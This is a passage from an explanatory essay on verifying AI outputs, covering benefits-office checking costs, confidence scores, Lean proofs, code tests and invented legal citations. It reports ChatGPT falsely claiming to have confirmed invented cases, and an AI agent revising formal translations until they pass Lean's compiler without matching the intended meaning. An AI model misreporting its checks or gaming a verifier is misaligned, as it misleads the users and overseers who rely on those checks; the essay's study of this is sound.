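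**A legal citation.** Magnus recalls two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. Its ability to discuss the law was no evidence that it could cite real cases, and its reassurance came from the same unreliable process. A tool that retrieves cases from a database needs its own track record, and probably separate ones for finding real cases and for describing what the court decided, because it may be very reliable at the first and less so at the second.

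Suppose a new version of the benefits office's system decides 99% of claims correctly, so it gets 100 of 10,000 claims wrong. Suppose also that 80 of those errors are among the 120 claims from grandparents raising their grandchildren. The system is then wrong on two thirds of these grandparents' claims, compared with about 0.2% of the other 9,880.

A caseworker who knows only the overall figure might reasonably accept the system's refusal of a grandparent. On Sosa's account, she has a rational basis for relying on the system, but her belief is not justified because the system isn't reliable for this case. She isn't at fault, because she could not have known, but the office could have measured accuracy by household type, although a random sample of 400 decisions would have contained only about five from this group. Once she learns of the pattern, the 99% figure no longer gives her a reason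 to accept such a refusal.

### Being justified in acting

A caseworker who relies on an AI output to send a refusal needs more than a justified belief that the output is correct, because if she is wrong, someone else may be unable to pay their rent. Someone who uses a chatbot's date in a pub quiz may have equally good evidence, but risks only losing a point. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* distinguishes epistemic justification, which concerns belief, from moral justification. Similarly, Ferrario and colleagues hold that reliability gives people reasons to use an output in deciding what to do, but that other considerations can defeat those reasons.

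One such consideration is whether the people affected have agreed to the risk. Pritchard imagines someone who tears up an acquaintance's lottery ticket after considering only the odds. He uses the example to show that this person did not know the ticket had lost. But it also shows that being almost certainly right does not entitle people to gamble with what belongs to someone else, especially when they could have looked up the result. A caseworker who accepts an unchecked output when they could open the payslips is in a similar position.

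The severity of an error matters too. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that a few egregious mistakes, however rare, can stop people regarding an algorithm as reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* defends reliabilism against this argument. The two sides might agree more readily about what to do. One refusal that leaves a family homeless barely changes the error rate, but it may be a good reason to stop sending refusals automatically.

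People can also be entitled to act on an output they are not justified in believing. If the system flags a claimant as possibly destitute, and only 30% of such flags are correct, the caseworker should not believe that the claimant is destitute. She may still be right to send a small emergency payment while she finds out.

The caseworker also cannot share the blame with the system, as she might with a colleague who gave her false information. Freiman notes that philosophers usually assign responsibility for an AI system's outputs to the people and organisations behind it. The office is one of them, because it chose which decisions to accept unchecked. Now that it knows about the grandparents, it can send their 120 claims to caseworkers. Whether it should also check the other 9,880 decisions, which include 20 errors, depends on how much harm those errors would do and how much work the checks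 would take.

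## How much checking is worth its cost?

The benefits office can check every draft, some drafts or none. Checking takes staff time, but so do missed errors, because someone later has to handle the appeal and pay the arrears. If the office measures both in minutes, it can work out how much checking is worth doing.

### A single check

Suppose caseworkers must either do the same fixed check on every draft or skip it altogether. The check makes a difference only if the draft is wrong and the caseworker spots the error. The office then avoids the cost of an escaped error but still has to repair the draft. The check therefore pays when:

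error rate × catch rate × (cost of an escaped error − cost of repair) > cost of the check

Suppose an error that goes out undetected creates 600 minutes of work, while repairing the draft beforehand takes 10. If 2% of drafts are wrong and a check catches 75% of them, it saves an average of 0.02 × 0.75 × 590 = 8.9 minutes per draft, so a five-minute check is worth doing. Five minutes is realistic for some checks. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites an American state where experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes to check the income in a food assistance case.

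If caseworkers wrongly flag 5% of correct drafts and spend 10 minutes clearing each one, these false alarms add about half a minute per draft to the check. On these figures, the check would no longer be worth doing if the error rate fell below about 1.2%.

Factories have long used a simpler version. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes a rule that W. Edwards Deming, an expert on industrial quality, published in 1986. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is above the result, it inspects every part, and otherwise it inspects none. The formula has no catch rate, so it treats inspection as perfect. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists other assumptions, including that a defective part always makes the finished product fail a final test. A benefits decision has no such test, and a wrong refusal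 may be discovered only if the claimant appeals.

### How long should a caseworker look?

A caseworker can also decide how long to spend on a draft. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice with the search theory that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy during the Second World War. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − exp(−*V*/κ),

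where κ is the mean time it takes to find an error that is present. If κ is five minutes, a caseworker finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each extra five minutes finds the same share of the remaining errors, so the gains shrink.

Let *e* be the error rate, *R* the cost of repair and *c* the cost of an escaped error (not the catch rate, as in the first section). The expected total cost per draft is then

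*V* + *eR* + *e*(*c* − *R*) exp(−*V*/κ).

The first term is the checking time. The second is the minimum loss, *R*, from every error, and the third is the additional loss from errors that checking misses.

One more minute of checking adds a minute to the first term and reduces the third. The reduction is fastest at the start, when it is *e*(*c* − *R*)/κ minutes for each minute of checking. If that is less than 1, even the first minute costs more than it saves. Checking therefore pays only if

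*e* > κ/(*c* − *R*).

This is the checking threshold. When *e* is above it, the caseworker should keep checking until another minute of checking would save only a minute. The best checking time is therefore *V* = κ × ln(*e*/threshold).

With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The office's AI is wrong on 2% of drafts, so checking is worthwhile, and the best check lasts about 4.3 minutes. With checks of that length, caseworkers catch about 115 of the 200 errors in 10,000 drafts and miss the other 85.

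| Checking time per draft | Errors that escape, out of 200 | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 12.0 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 134 | 10.1 minutes |
| 4.3 minutes | 85 | 9.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 27 | 11.8 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 10 | 15.8 minutes |

A 15-minute check catches nearly every error but takes more time than not checking at all, even after counting the time lost to escaped errors. This result depends heavily on Lijo's illustrative figure of 600 minutes lost per escaped error. If the figure were 6,000 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.08%, the best check would last about 16 minutes, and only about eight errors would escape.

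### A better AI or an easier check?

Suppose the office's previous AI was wrong on 10% of drafts. The best check for that system would have lasted 12.3 minutes, and 85 errors would have escaped, the same number as with the new one. Lijo shows that, in general, a more accurate AI saves time above the threshold but does not reduce the number of escaped errors.

This happens because the caseworker keeps checking until the remaining risk is too small to justify another minute. That level of risk depends on κ, *c* and *R*, but not on how many errors there were at the start, so with a better AI she reaches it sooner. Escaped errors fall only once the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%, when she no longer checks at all.

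Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that go undetected. If the office linked each figure in a draft to the payslip it came from, and this halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.42%. The best check would take 3.9 minutes, and 42 errors would go undetected instead of 85.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

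### The cost of over-trust

A caseworker who thinks the AI is more accurate than it is will stop checking too early. Suppose the true error rate is *m* times what she believes. As long as she still does some checking, she spends κ ln *m* fewer minutes on each draft, but *m* times as many errors escape, which adds κ(*m* − 1) to the loss from errors. Her net loss per draft is κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

Suppose an AI is wrong on 20% of drafts but the reviewer believes it is wrong on 2%. She checks each draft for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8, so 847 of 10,000 decisions go out wrong instead of 85. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft.

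If the true rate is 2% but she believes it is 0.2%, she doesn't check at all, because 0.2% is below the threshold. A manager who timed the work would record about 735 fewer hours a month spent on checking and repairs. The 115 additional wrong decisions would take up about 1,150 hours, much of it perhaps in another department.

Lijo advises people who are unsure about an AI to err on the side of distrust. Believing the AI is ten times worse than it is wastes only 7 minutes per draft, while believing it is ten times better wastes 33.5. But this advice does not suit the benefits office. At a 2% error rate, tenfold over-trust wastes just 2.5 minutes per draft, because at worst nobody checks. With these figures, over-trust is the worse mistake only if the AI is wrong more than about 3% of the time.

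Lijo also reanalyses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Using AI therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

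The consultants may have over-trusted GPT-4, or they may have checked little because mistakes in an experiment had few consequences for them. The data fit both explanations, and Lijo has directly tested the over-trust prediction only on AI reviewers.

### Uncertain and uneven error rates

The office has to estimate its error rate. If it finds eight errors in a random sample of 400 drafts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.9% and 3.9%. The best checking time then ranges from almost nothing to more than seven minutes. To establish that the rate is below the threshold, the office would have to audit about 350 drafts and find no errors.

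An average error rate can also mislead. The earlier system made 80 of its 100 errors on 120 grandparents' claims. If the office used only the 1% average, it would check every draft for about 50 seconds, which would take 138 hours and let 85 errors through. If it instead spent 22 minutes on each grandparent's claim and skipped the rest, checking would take 44 hours and let about 21 errors through. The other 9,880 claims have an error rate of 0.2%, so checking them isn't worthwhile at these costs.

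The search formula also simplifies by assuming at most one error per draft and a caseworker who uses all her planned time. Lijo calculates that if she stops at the first error she finds, 0.60% of drafts go out wrong when the AI's error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more errors get through with the better AI.

Some errors can't be found in the file. For example, Chohlas-Wood notes that income from a job the applicant never disclosed would probably leave no trace in the documents. Wolfe and colleagues found that people are worse at finding rare targets, so κ may also rise as the AI improves and its errors become rarer. If κ doubled to 10 minutes at a 2% error rate, about 170 of the 200 errors would go undetected.

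### Checking only the doubtful drafts

If an AI system gives each draft a useful confidence score, the office can accept drafts above a chosen score and send the rest to caseworkers. *READY or Not* (2026) traces this method to Chow's work on the best rule for rejecting uncertain classifications, and treats human review as part of the system to evaluate.

*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) uses this approach to collect battery data from published sources. It calculates the remaining error rate by multiplying the error rate among automatically accepted outputs by the share of outputs accepted automatically, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. It also sets stricter thresholds for critical facts, such as a battery's chemistry. The benefits office might likewise set a stricter threshold for refusals.

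Suppose 8,000 of the office's drafts have high scores and contain 50 errors, while the other 2,000 contain 150. The high-scoring drafts have an error rate of about 0.6%, so the office accepts them unchecked. The best check for the others takes 10.9 minutes per draft and misses 17 errors. In total, the office misses 67 errors and spends 363 hours checking, compared with 85 errors and 716 hours if caseworkers check every draft for 4.3 minutes.

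This works only if the scores are informative. A score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs are right, so that 90% of outputs scored at 90% are correct. With a checking threshold of 0.85%, the office should accept a draft unchecked only if its calibrated confidence is above 99.15%. If the AI is overconfident, and 2% of the drafts it scores at 99.5% are wrong, caseworkers will skip drafts they should check.

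The office can often correct overconfidence by comparing past confidence scores with results and rescaling the scores. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) did this for a model that classifies road crashes. Rescaling left the model's classifications unchanged but made its confidence more useful for deciding which records people should review. When the researchers held back the 20% of 718 records the model was least certain about, its performance score on the rest rose from 0.52 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect. This is a modest gain for reviewing a fifth of the records.

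Rescaling doesn't help if wrong outputs receive the same scores as right ones. In the benefits office, the 8,000 high-scoring drafts would then contain 160 errors. With the same 363 hours of checking, caseworkers would let about 165 errors through in total, but only 129 if they spread those hours evenly over all 10,000 drafts. Using such a score is therefore worse than using none, because caseworkers spend a long time on some drafts and ignore others that are just as likely to be wrong.

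In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much confidence scores could reduce human review. He ran six document tasks typical of financial firms on four AI models and calculated what share of the output people would have to check to keep remaining errors to 1%. He chose the score threshold for review on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Setup | Share of output to review | Tests in which errors stayed within 1% |
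|---|---|---|
| Plain answer, no confidence score | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Citations and a confidence score | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, plus a second pass in which the AI checks its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Citations and scores roughly halved the work of review, without making the AI's answers more accurate. Adding the second pass reduced review only slightly further, and the system took 2.3 times as long as the plain setup. Even that small saving is doubtful, because Ahuja calculates that someone who already knew where the errors were would have had to review 47% of this setup's output to meet the 1% limit. Reviewing 44% was therefore probably too little.

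Results also varied by task. When models summarised real company filings, their confidence was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong statements. The study was small, and four of the six tasks used artificial documents that were cleaner than real ones.

A threshold that worked on past cases can fail on new ones, as happened in three of Ahuja's 20 tests with citations and scores. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore chooses the threshold using an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted outputs, rather than only the rate measured in a sample.

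An answer that is likely to be wrong can be less worth checking than one whose error is easier to fix. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated the value of reviewing an answer by multiplying its risk of error by how easily someone could fix the error and how serious it was. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Nearly all the answers selected were wrong, whether they were ranked by review value or by risk alone. But about 102 of those selected by review value had errors that someone could fix using the available evidence, compared with 43 of those selected by risk.

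The value ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because they tended to be harder to fix. Park and colleagues gave no credit for stopping a wrong answer without correcting it. A benefits office would want to give that credit, since a caseworker who cannot yet work out the right decision can still delay the letter.

Chohlas-Wood simulated a similar choice for SNAP, the American food assistance program. In one method, a statistical model ranked cases by risk and reviewers then searched them for errors. In the other, an AI flagged specific discrepancies, such as wages that did not match a payslip. He assumed checking a flag would take five minutes and 80% of flags would be real, while searching one part of a file would take ten minutes and find errors there half the time.

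Under these assumptions, using both methods together brought 26 of 27 states and other jurisdictions below a 6% payment error rate. Risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much in the jurisdictions where they also achieved this. The simulation shows how valuable it could be to tell reviewers exactly where to look, but it doesn't show that AI can produce flags this good, which Chohlas-Wood calls an open question.

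### Busy reviewers

So far, a minute of checking has counted as one minute. It should count as more when drafts are waiting, because time spent on one draft delays all those behind it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes this delay in a model similar to Lijo's. In Lijo's notation and without repair time, its threshold is θκ/*c*, where θ is the cost of a minute of a reviewer's time.

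If θ is 1, the threshold is 0.83%. If a backlog doubles θ, the threshold rises to 1.7%, the best check takes less than a minute, and about 167 of the 200 errors go undetected. Once θ reaches 3, no amount of checking is worthwhile. Reviewers who check less when they are busy may therefore have good reason to, rather than being careless or biased. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods often bring more difficult cases, so checking can fall just when errors are most common.

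AI can also lengthen a queue even when it shortens the average task, because waiting times also depend on how much task lengths vary. In one of their examples, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, each task needs half an hour of review, but 15% of the outputs contain an error that review misses and that later takes more than two hours to fix. The average falls to 51 minutes per task. Yet if a new task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without it, because the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. In this example, AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time without it.

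To know whether AI relieves an overloaded team, a manager has to count the time spent on errors that come back. With 4.3-minute checks, the benefits office spends 735 hours a month on checking and repairs, which is within the team's 1,200 available hours. But if all 85 errors that the checks miss return to the same team at 600 minutes each, the total is 1,582 hours, and the backlog will grow every month. If the claimants never appeal, the team can keep up and the AI seems to need little staff time, but only because the claimants are left to live with the uncorrected errors.

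### Who pays for an escaped error?

The calculation depends on who makes it. Suppose a wrong refusal takes up only 30 minutes of the caseworker's own time, when an appeal comes back to her. Checking then saves her time only if the AI is wrong in more than 5/20, or 25%, of cases. If she considers only her own time, she should approve every draft without checking when the AI is wrong 2% of the time. At that error rate, a missed error would have to take up more than 260 minutes of her time before checking saved her any.

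In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study this conflict of interest. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. She weighs success against her own effort, while her employer usually has more at stake. Small changes in the AI's ability or her own can make her switch abruptly between these options.

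As a result, the employer can end up with worse work than before it introduced AI, even if the worker is rational and knows exactly how accurate the AI is. This is more likely if the worker overestimates the AI. A better AI can also make it more likely, because a worker who is poor at spotting errors may start to delegate to save effort, even though she would do the task more accurately by hand.

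Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. With AI, the clinician's average time per case fell from 173 to 117 seconds, and the number of cases read completely correctly fell from 17 to 15. This is far too little data to test the theory, but it shows how a worker can save time while the employer gets slightly worse results.

An employer can reduce the conflict by giving workers more of the benefit from correct work, or by rewarding checking directly. In the model, rewards for checking lead more workers to verify the work they delegate. In practice, the benefits office can observe only signs of checking, such as which documents a caseworker opened, and she could open them all without reading them.

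The office's own costs may also differ from those of the people it serves. Under a 2025 federal law, American states must pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The charge starts at 5% of the benefits, or hundreds of millions of dollars a year for some states. It is due to begin on 1 October 2027, although a Senate committee has proposed a one-year delay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026). In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, the review needed to avoid the charge generally cost far less than the charge.

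FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, points out that the SNAP payment error rate leaves out benefits that states wrongly deny. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from an association of state agencies, confirms that it does not measure denials. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service tracks mistakes in denying, ending or suspending benefits through a separate rate. That rate was 43.81% for fiscal year 2024, according to a later FRAC article (2026), but it includes procedural failures, so it is not the share of people wrongly refused. FRAC argues that states now face penalties for payment errors but have no matching incentive to protect access.

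*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) reports that SNAP cases fell 10% between June 2025 and April 2026, even as unemployment rose slightly. Some commentators blame the new charge, but the fall alone isn't enough to tell how many of the people who left the program still qualified.

For a state that considers only this charge, *c* is large for an overpayment and zero for a wrongful refusal. The state would have good reason to check every case it was about to pay and none it was about to refuse. For a family that loses its food assistance, these values are reversed.

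## Which outputs can be verified, and what does a passed check prove?

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error by hand, but if someone proposes 89 and 97, a single multiplication confirms that they are correct. The check is equally reliable whether the proposal came from a mathematician, a chatbot or a lucky guess.

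Other outputs have no such shortcut. If a draft says that a claimant has no income besides her wages, one payslip from a second job would refute it, but no single document could confirm it. The caseworker has to search the whole file, and undisclosed income may not appear there. Checking an output is also no easier than producing it when both take the same reasoning, which Sánchez says is why doctors gain little from an AI's proposed diagnosis.

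Whoever produces an output can often make it easier to check by doing extra work, such as linking each figure to a payslip or writing a proof in a form a computer can read. The table lists six kinds of output, roughly from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Output | Available check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | Calculate it | Why the general claim fails |
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
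| Code | Run tests | Inputs and qualities that no test covers |
| Claim with a source | Find the source and read it | Whether the source is right |
| Forecast | Wait for the outcome | Whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky |
| Judgement with no agreed standard | Ask other people | Which of them is right |

### A counterexample anyone can calculate

The Jacobian conjecture was a famous open problem about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture held that if the two lists have the same length and the map is reversible near every point, meaning that different inputs close together never give the same output, then another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. To test for reversibility near every point, mathematicians calculate the map's Jacobian determinant from its derivatives. The map passes if the determinant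 is a constant other than zero.

On 20 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on X and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. The map turns three numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A reader has to confirm that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, which is tedious by hand but quick on a computer. The reader also has to confirm that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reverse map would have to send that point back to three different points, so none exists.

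Checking the second fact takes only school arithmetic. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. The first output is therefore (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, as required.

The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. Its determinant could have contained about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them had to cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map.

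Several mathematicians verified the result independently, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it with Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their entry has the same date as Alpöge's post.

The calculation proves that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. It leaves the two-dimensional case open and doesn't explain why the map works, which mathematicians worked out afterwards. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs lead to the same output. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step of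 the construction, but the proof doesn't depend on one.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, so they need a proof rather than a calculation. A long proof in ordinary prose is hard to review, and an AI can write a false one as fluently as a true one. Proof assistants deal with this by requiring the author to write the proof in a formal language. Many AI projects use one called Lean, and a result in Lean comes about in three steps:

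1. Someone writes the statement to be proved, usually with definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. A person or an AI looks for a proof. Lean reports an error when a step fails, and the author tries again.
3. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof against the rules of logic.

Lean's kernel is only a couple of thousand lines long, according to the university lecture *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. The kernel rejects any invalid step, whatever its source, so the AI that found the proof doesn't need to be reliable. People do have to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for specialists to examine closely.

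People who rely on a machine-checked proof also have to read the statement it proves. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. Its proof is hundreds of pages long and beyond most readers, but its statement is short. A reader who accepts the Lean kernel's check of the proof needs to confirm only that the Lean statement, with its definitions and assumptions, expresses the theorem. Miranda sees this as a way to expand human oversight, since people check the short statement and a machine checks the long proof. But he considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

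### A true theorem about nothing

*Lecture 6* shows how this can go wrong with the claim that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. A faithful version in Lean would be:

- For every natural number *p*, if *p* is prime and *p* is greater than 2, then *p* is odd.

Lean also accepts a proof of this version:

- For every natural number *p*, if *p* is prime and *p* equals 4, then *p* is odd.

Since 4 is not prime, no number meets both conditions. In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so this theorem is true but empty. Lean would also accept a proof that every prime equal to 4 is greater than a million. The lecture names its faulty theorem "primes_are_odd", so anyone who saw only that name and a message that the proof had passed would be misled.

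The mistake is obvious here because the two conditions are side by side. In a research result, they might be hidden in definitions in separate files. Asking for an example that satisfies all the conditions is a useful precaution, and Lean can check the example too.

A formal statement can also be weaker than its author intended, or include cases that a mathematician would silently exclude. For example, functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines division by zero as zero.

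Tao warned about such problems in February 2026, shortly before the organisers of the First Proof challenge were due to publish their solutions to its ten problems. He expected many claims of AI-generated proofs. He wrote that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence, but that one produced by an AI without expert supervision may be unsatisfactory or even worthless.

One danger is that an author can add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, and an author who adds the desired theorem as a fourth can "prove" it in one line. The Lean command "#print axioms" lists every axiom that a proof depends on, so this trick is easy to detect. Tao also mentions malicious metaprogramming, which is code that runs inside Lean and can interfere with the checking.

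He also warns that a subtle error in the statement may let someone prove it "on a technicality", especially if an AI wrote both the statement and the proof. No command can rule out such an error, because the file does not contain what the author meant to say.

### How often do formal statements miss the point?

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Beyond Compilation* by having AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation compiles if Lean can interpret it, which requires every term to exist and fit with the others. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness to the original.

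Their main system was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages. Of its 227 translations, 198 (87.2%) compiled, but the researchers accepted only 131 (57.7%). Human reviewers then examined the 67 that compiled but were not accepted. A majority judged that 54 of these, nearly a quarter of all the agent's translations, did not match the textbook's meaning.

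In one example, the textbook says that if a non-empty set of matrices is closed under multiplication and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. The author took for granted that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity matrix. The translated statement is therefore false.

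Lean's error messages widened the gap between the share of translations that compiled and the share that were acceptable. Without any tools, GPT-5.2's translations compiled for 24% of the statements and were acceptable for 20%. With error messages alone, these figures rose to 89% and 56%. The agent could revise a translation until Lean stopped reporting errors, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled failed the test of meaning. Other checks may have the same weakness if an AI can consult them repeatedly while it works, because it can satisfy the check without doing what the user wanted.

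Newer models seem to do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for about 95% of the statements, and an AI judge accepted 83%. Two other AI reviews classified only four of the 54 rejections as real translation errors. Opus 5.5 did one of these reviews, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted, so the models' overall error rate is unknown.

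Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. On 69 rejected translations, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. Three reviewers gave the matrix translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Checking a translation takes expertise, even though it may be much less work than checking a proof.

A small experiment suggests the same. Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, asked seven people to write statements and proofs in Lean, with and without AI tools. Access to the tools raised the chance of getting both the statement and the proof right by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). The participant who relied on AI most had little experience of Lean and solved only one of six problems. That result is weak evidence because it comes from one person, and the tools were older than today's coding agents.

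Lean can help compare translations. If two people formalise a claim separately, Lean can check a proof that each version implies the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 equivalent, but found no proof for the rest. This method would expose a mistake in one version, but not a misunderstanding shared by both.

### Code that passes its tests

Software has the same gap between what someone specified and what they wanted. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose an AI writes a function that calculates regular monthly wages, and the benefits office tests it on ten ordinary sets of payslips. The function could pass all ten tests and still count a one-off back payment as regular wages, because none of the payslips included one. A function that only stored the ten expected answers would also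 pass.

The office should also know who wrote the tests. If the AI misread the regulations and then wrote both the function and its tests, the tests may be based on the same misreading and expect the wrong answer.

Formal verification can prove that a program meets its specification for every input. Miranda notes that Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access permissions. But if the benefits office's specification said to add up every payment in the month, a program that counted the back payment as regular wages would still be proved correct.

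METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with the opinions of the people responsible for the code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. An AI proposes a change to the code, called a patch, and passes if the patched code passes a set of tests. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

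The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted. They accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed.

Some of their reasons concerned quality, such as code that was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. The tests did not measure these problems, and a user might never notice them. But other patches damaged unrelated parts of the program or did not properly solve the original problem, so the tests had missed errors in how the software worked.

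The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. The AI systems had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The finding that tests omit much of what maintainers care about is likely to hold longer than the exact figure.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a test written to confirm one particular change may be too strict to accept other valid solutions. In a small check, METR found this in one of 27 problems.

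A passed test is also weaker evidence of the AI's general ability if the AI saw the solution during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) argues that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated in this way. A remembered patch may work, but it is little evidence of how the AI would handle a new problem.

### Three checks on a citation

Suppose a refusal letter cites regulation 14 for a limit on savings. A caseworker can ask whether regulation 14 exists, whether it sets that limit, and whether it is right to rely on it in this case. The regulation might have changed since the AI's training or apply only to another benefit.

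**Does the source exist?** A search can often answer this in seconds. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that matches citations against a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find. A flagged citation may be real but mistyped or absent from the collection, so someone still has to check each one.

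Many people skip even this check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI produced invented citations or other false material. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

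The problem now seems to be shrinking. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 by its end, though he may add more as he finds them. He largely credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. His database includes only fabrications that came to a court's attention, so it leaves out any that courts missed.

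Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and arrived at a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journal editors and reviewers caught only a fraction of them. Checking that a reference exists takes little effort, but it catches invented references only if someone does it.

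Lawyers have to check facts as well as precedents. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal that contained police testimony ChatGPT had invented. The testimony had to be checked against the trial record, because a database of past judgments could not have exposed the invention.

**Does the source say this?** A citation can point to a real case but misstate what the court decided. Charlotin lists a British case from November 2025 in which a lawyer's material included one invented case and misrepresented four others. Checking only whether the cases existed would have flagged just the invented one.

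Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. A proper correction would have required him to open the judgments and compare them with his argument. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

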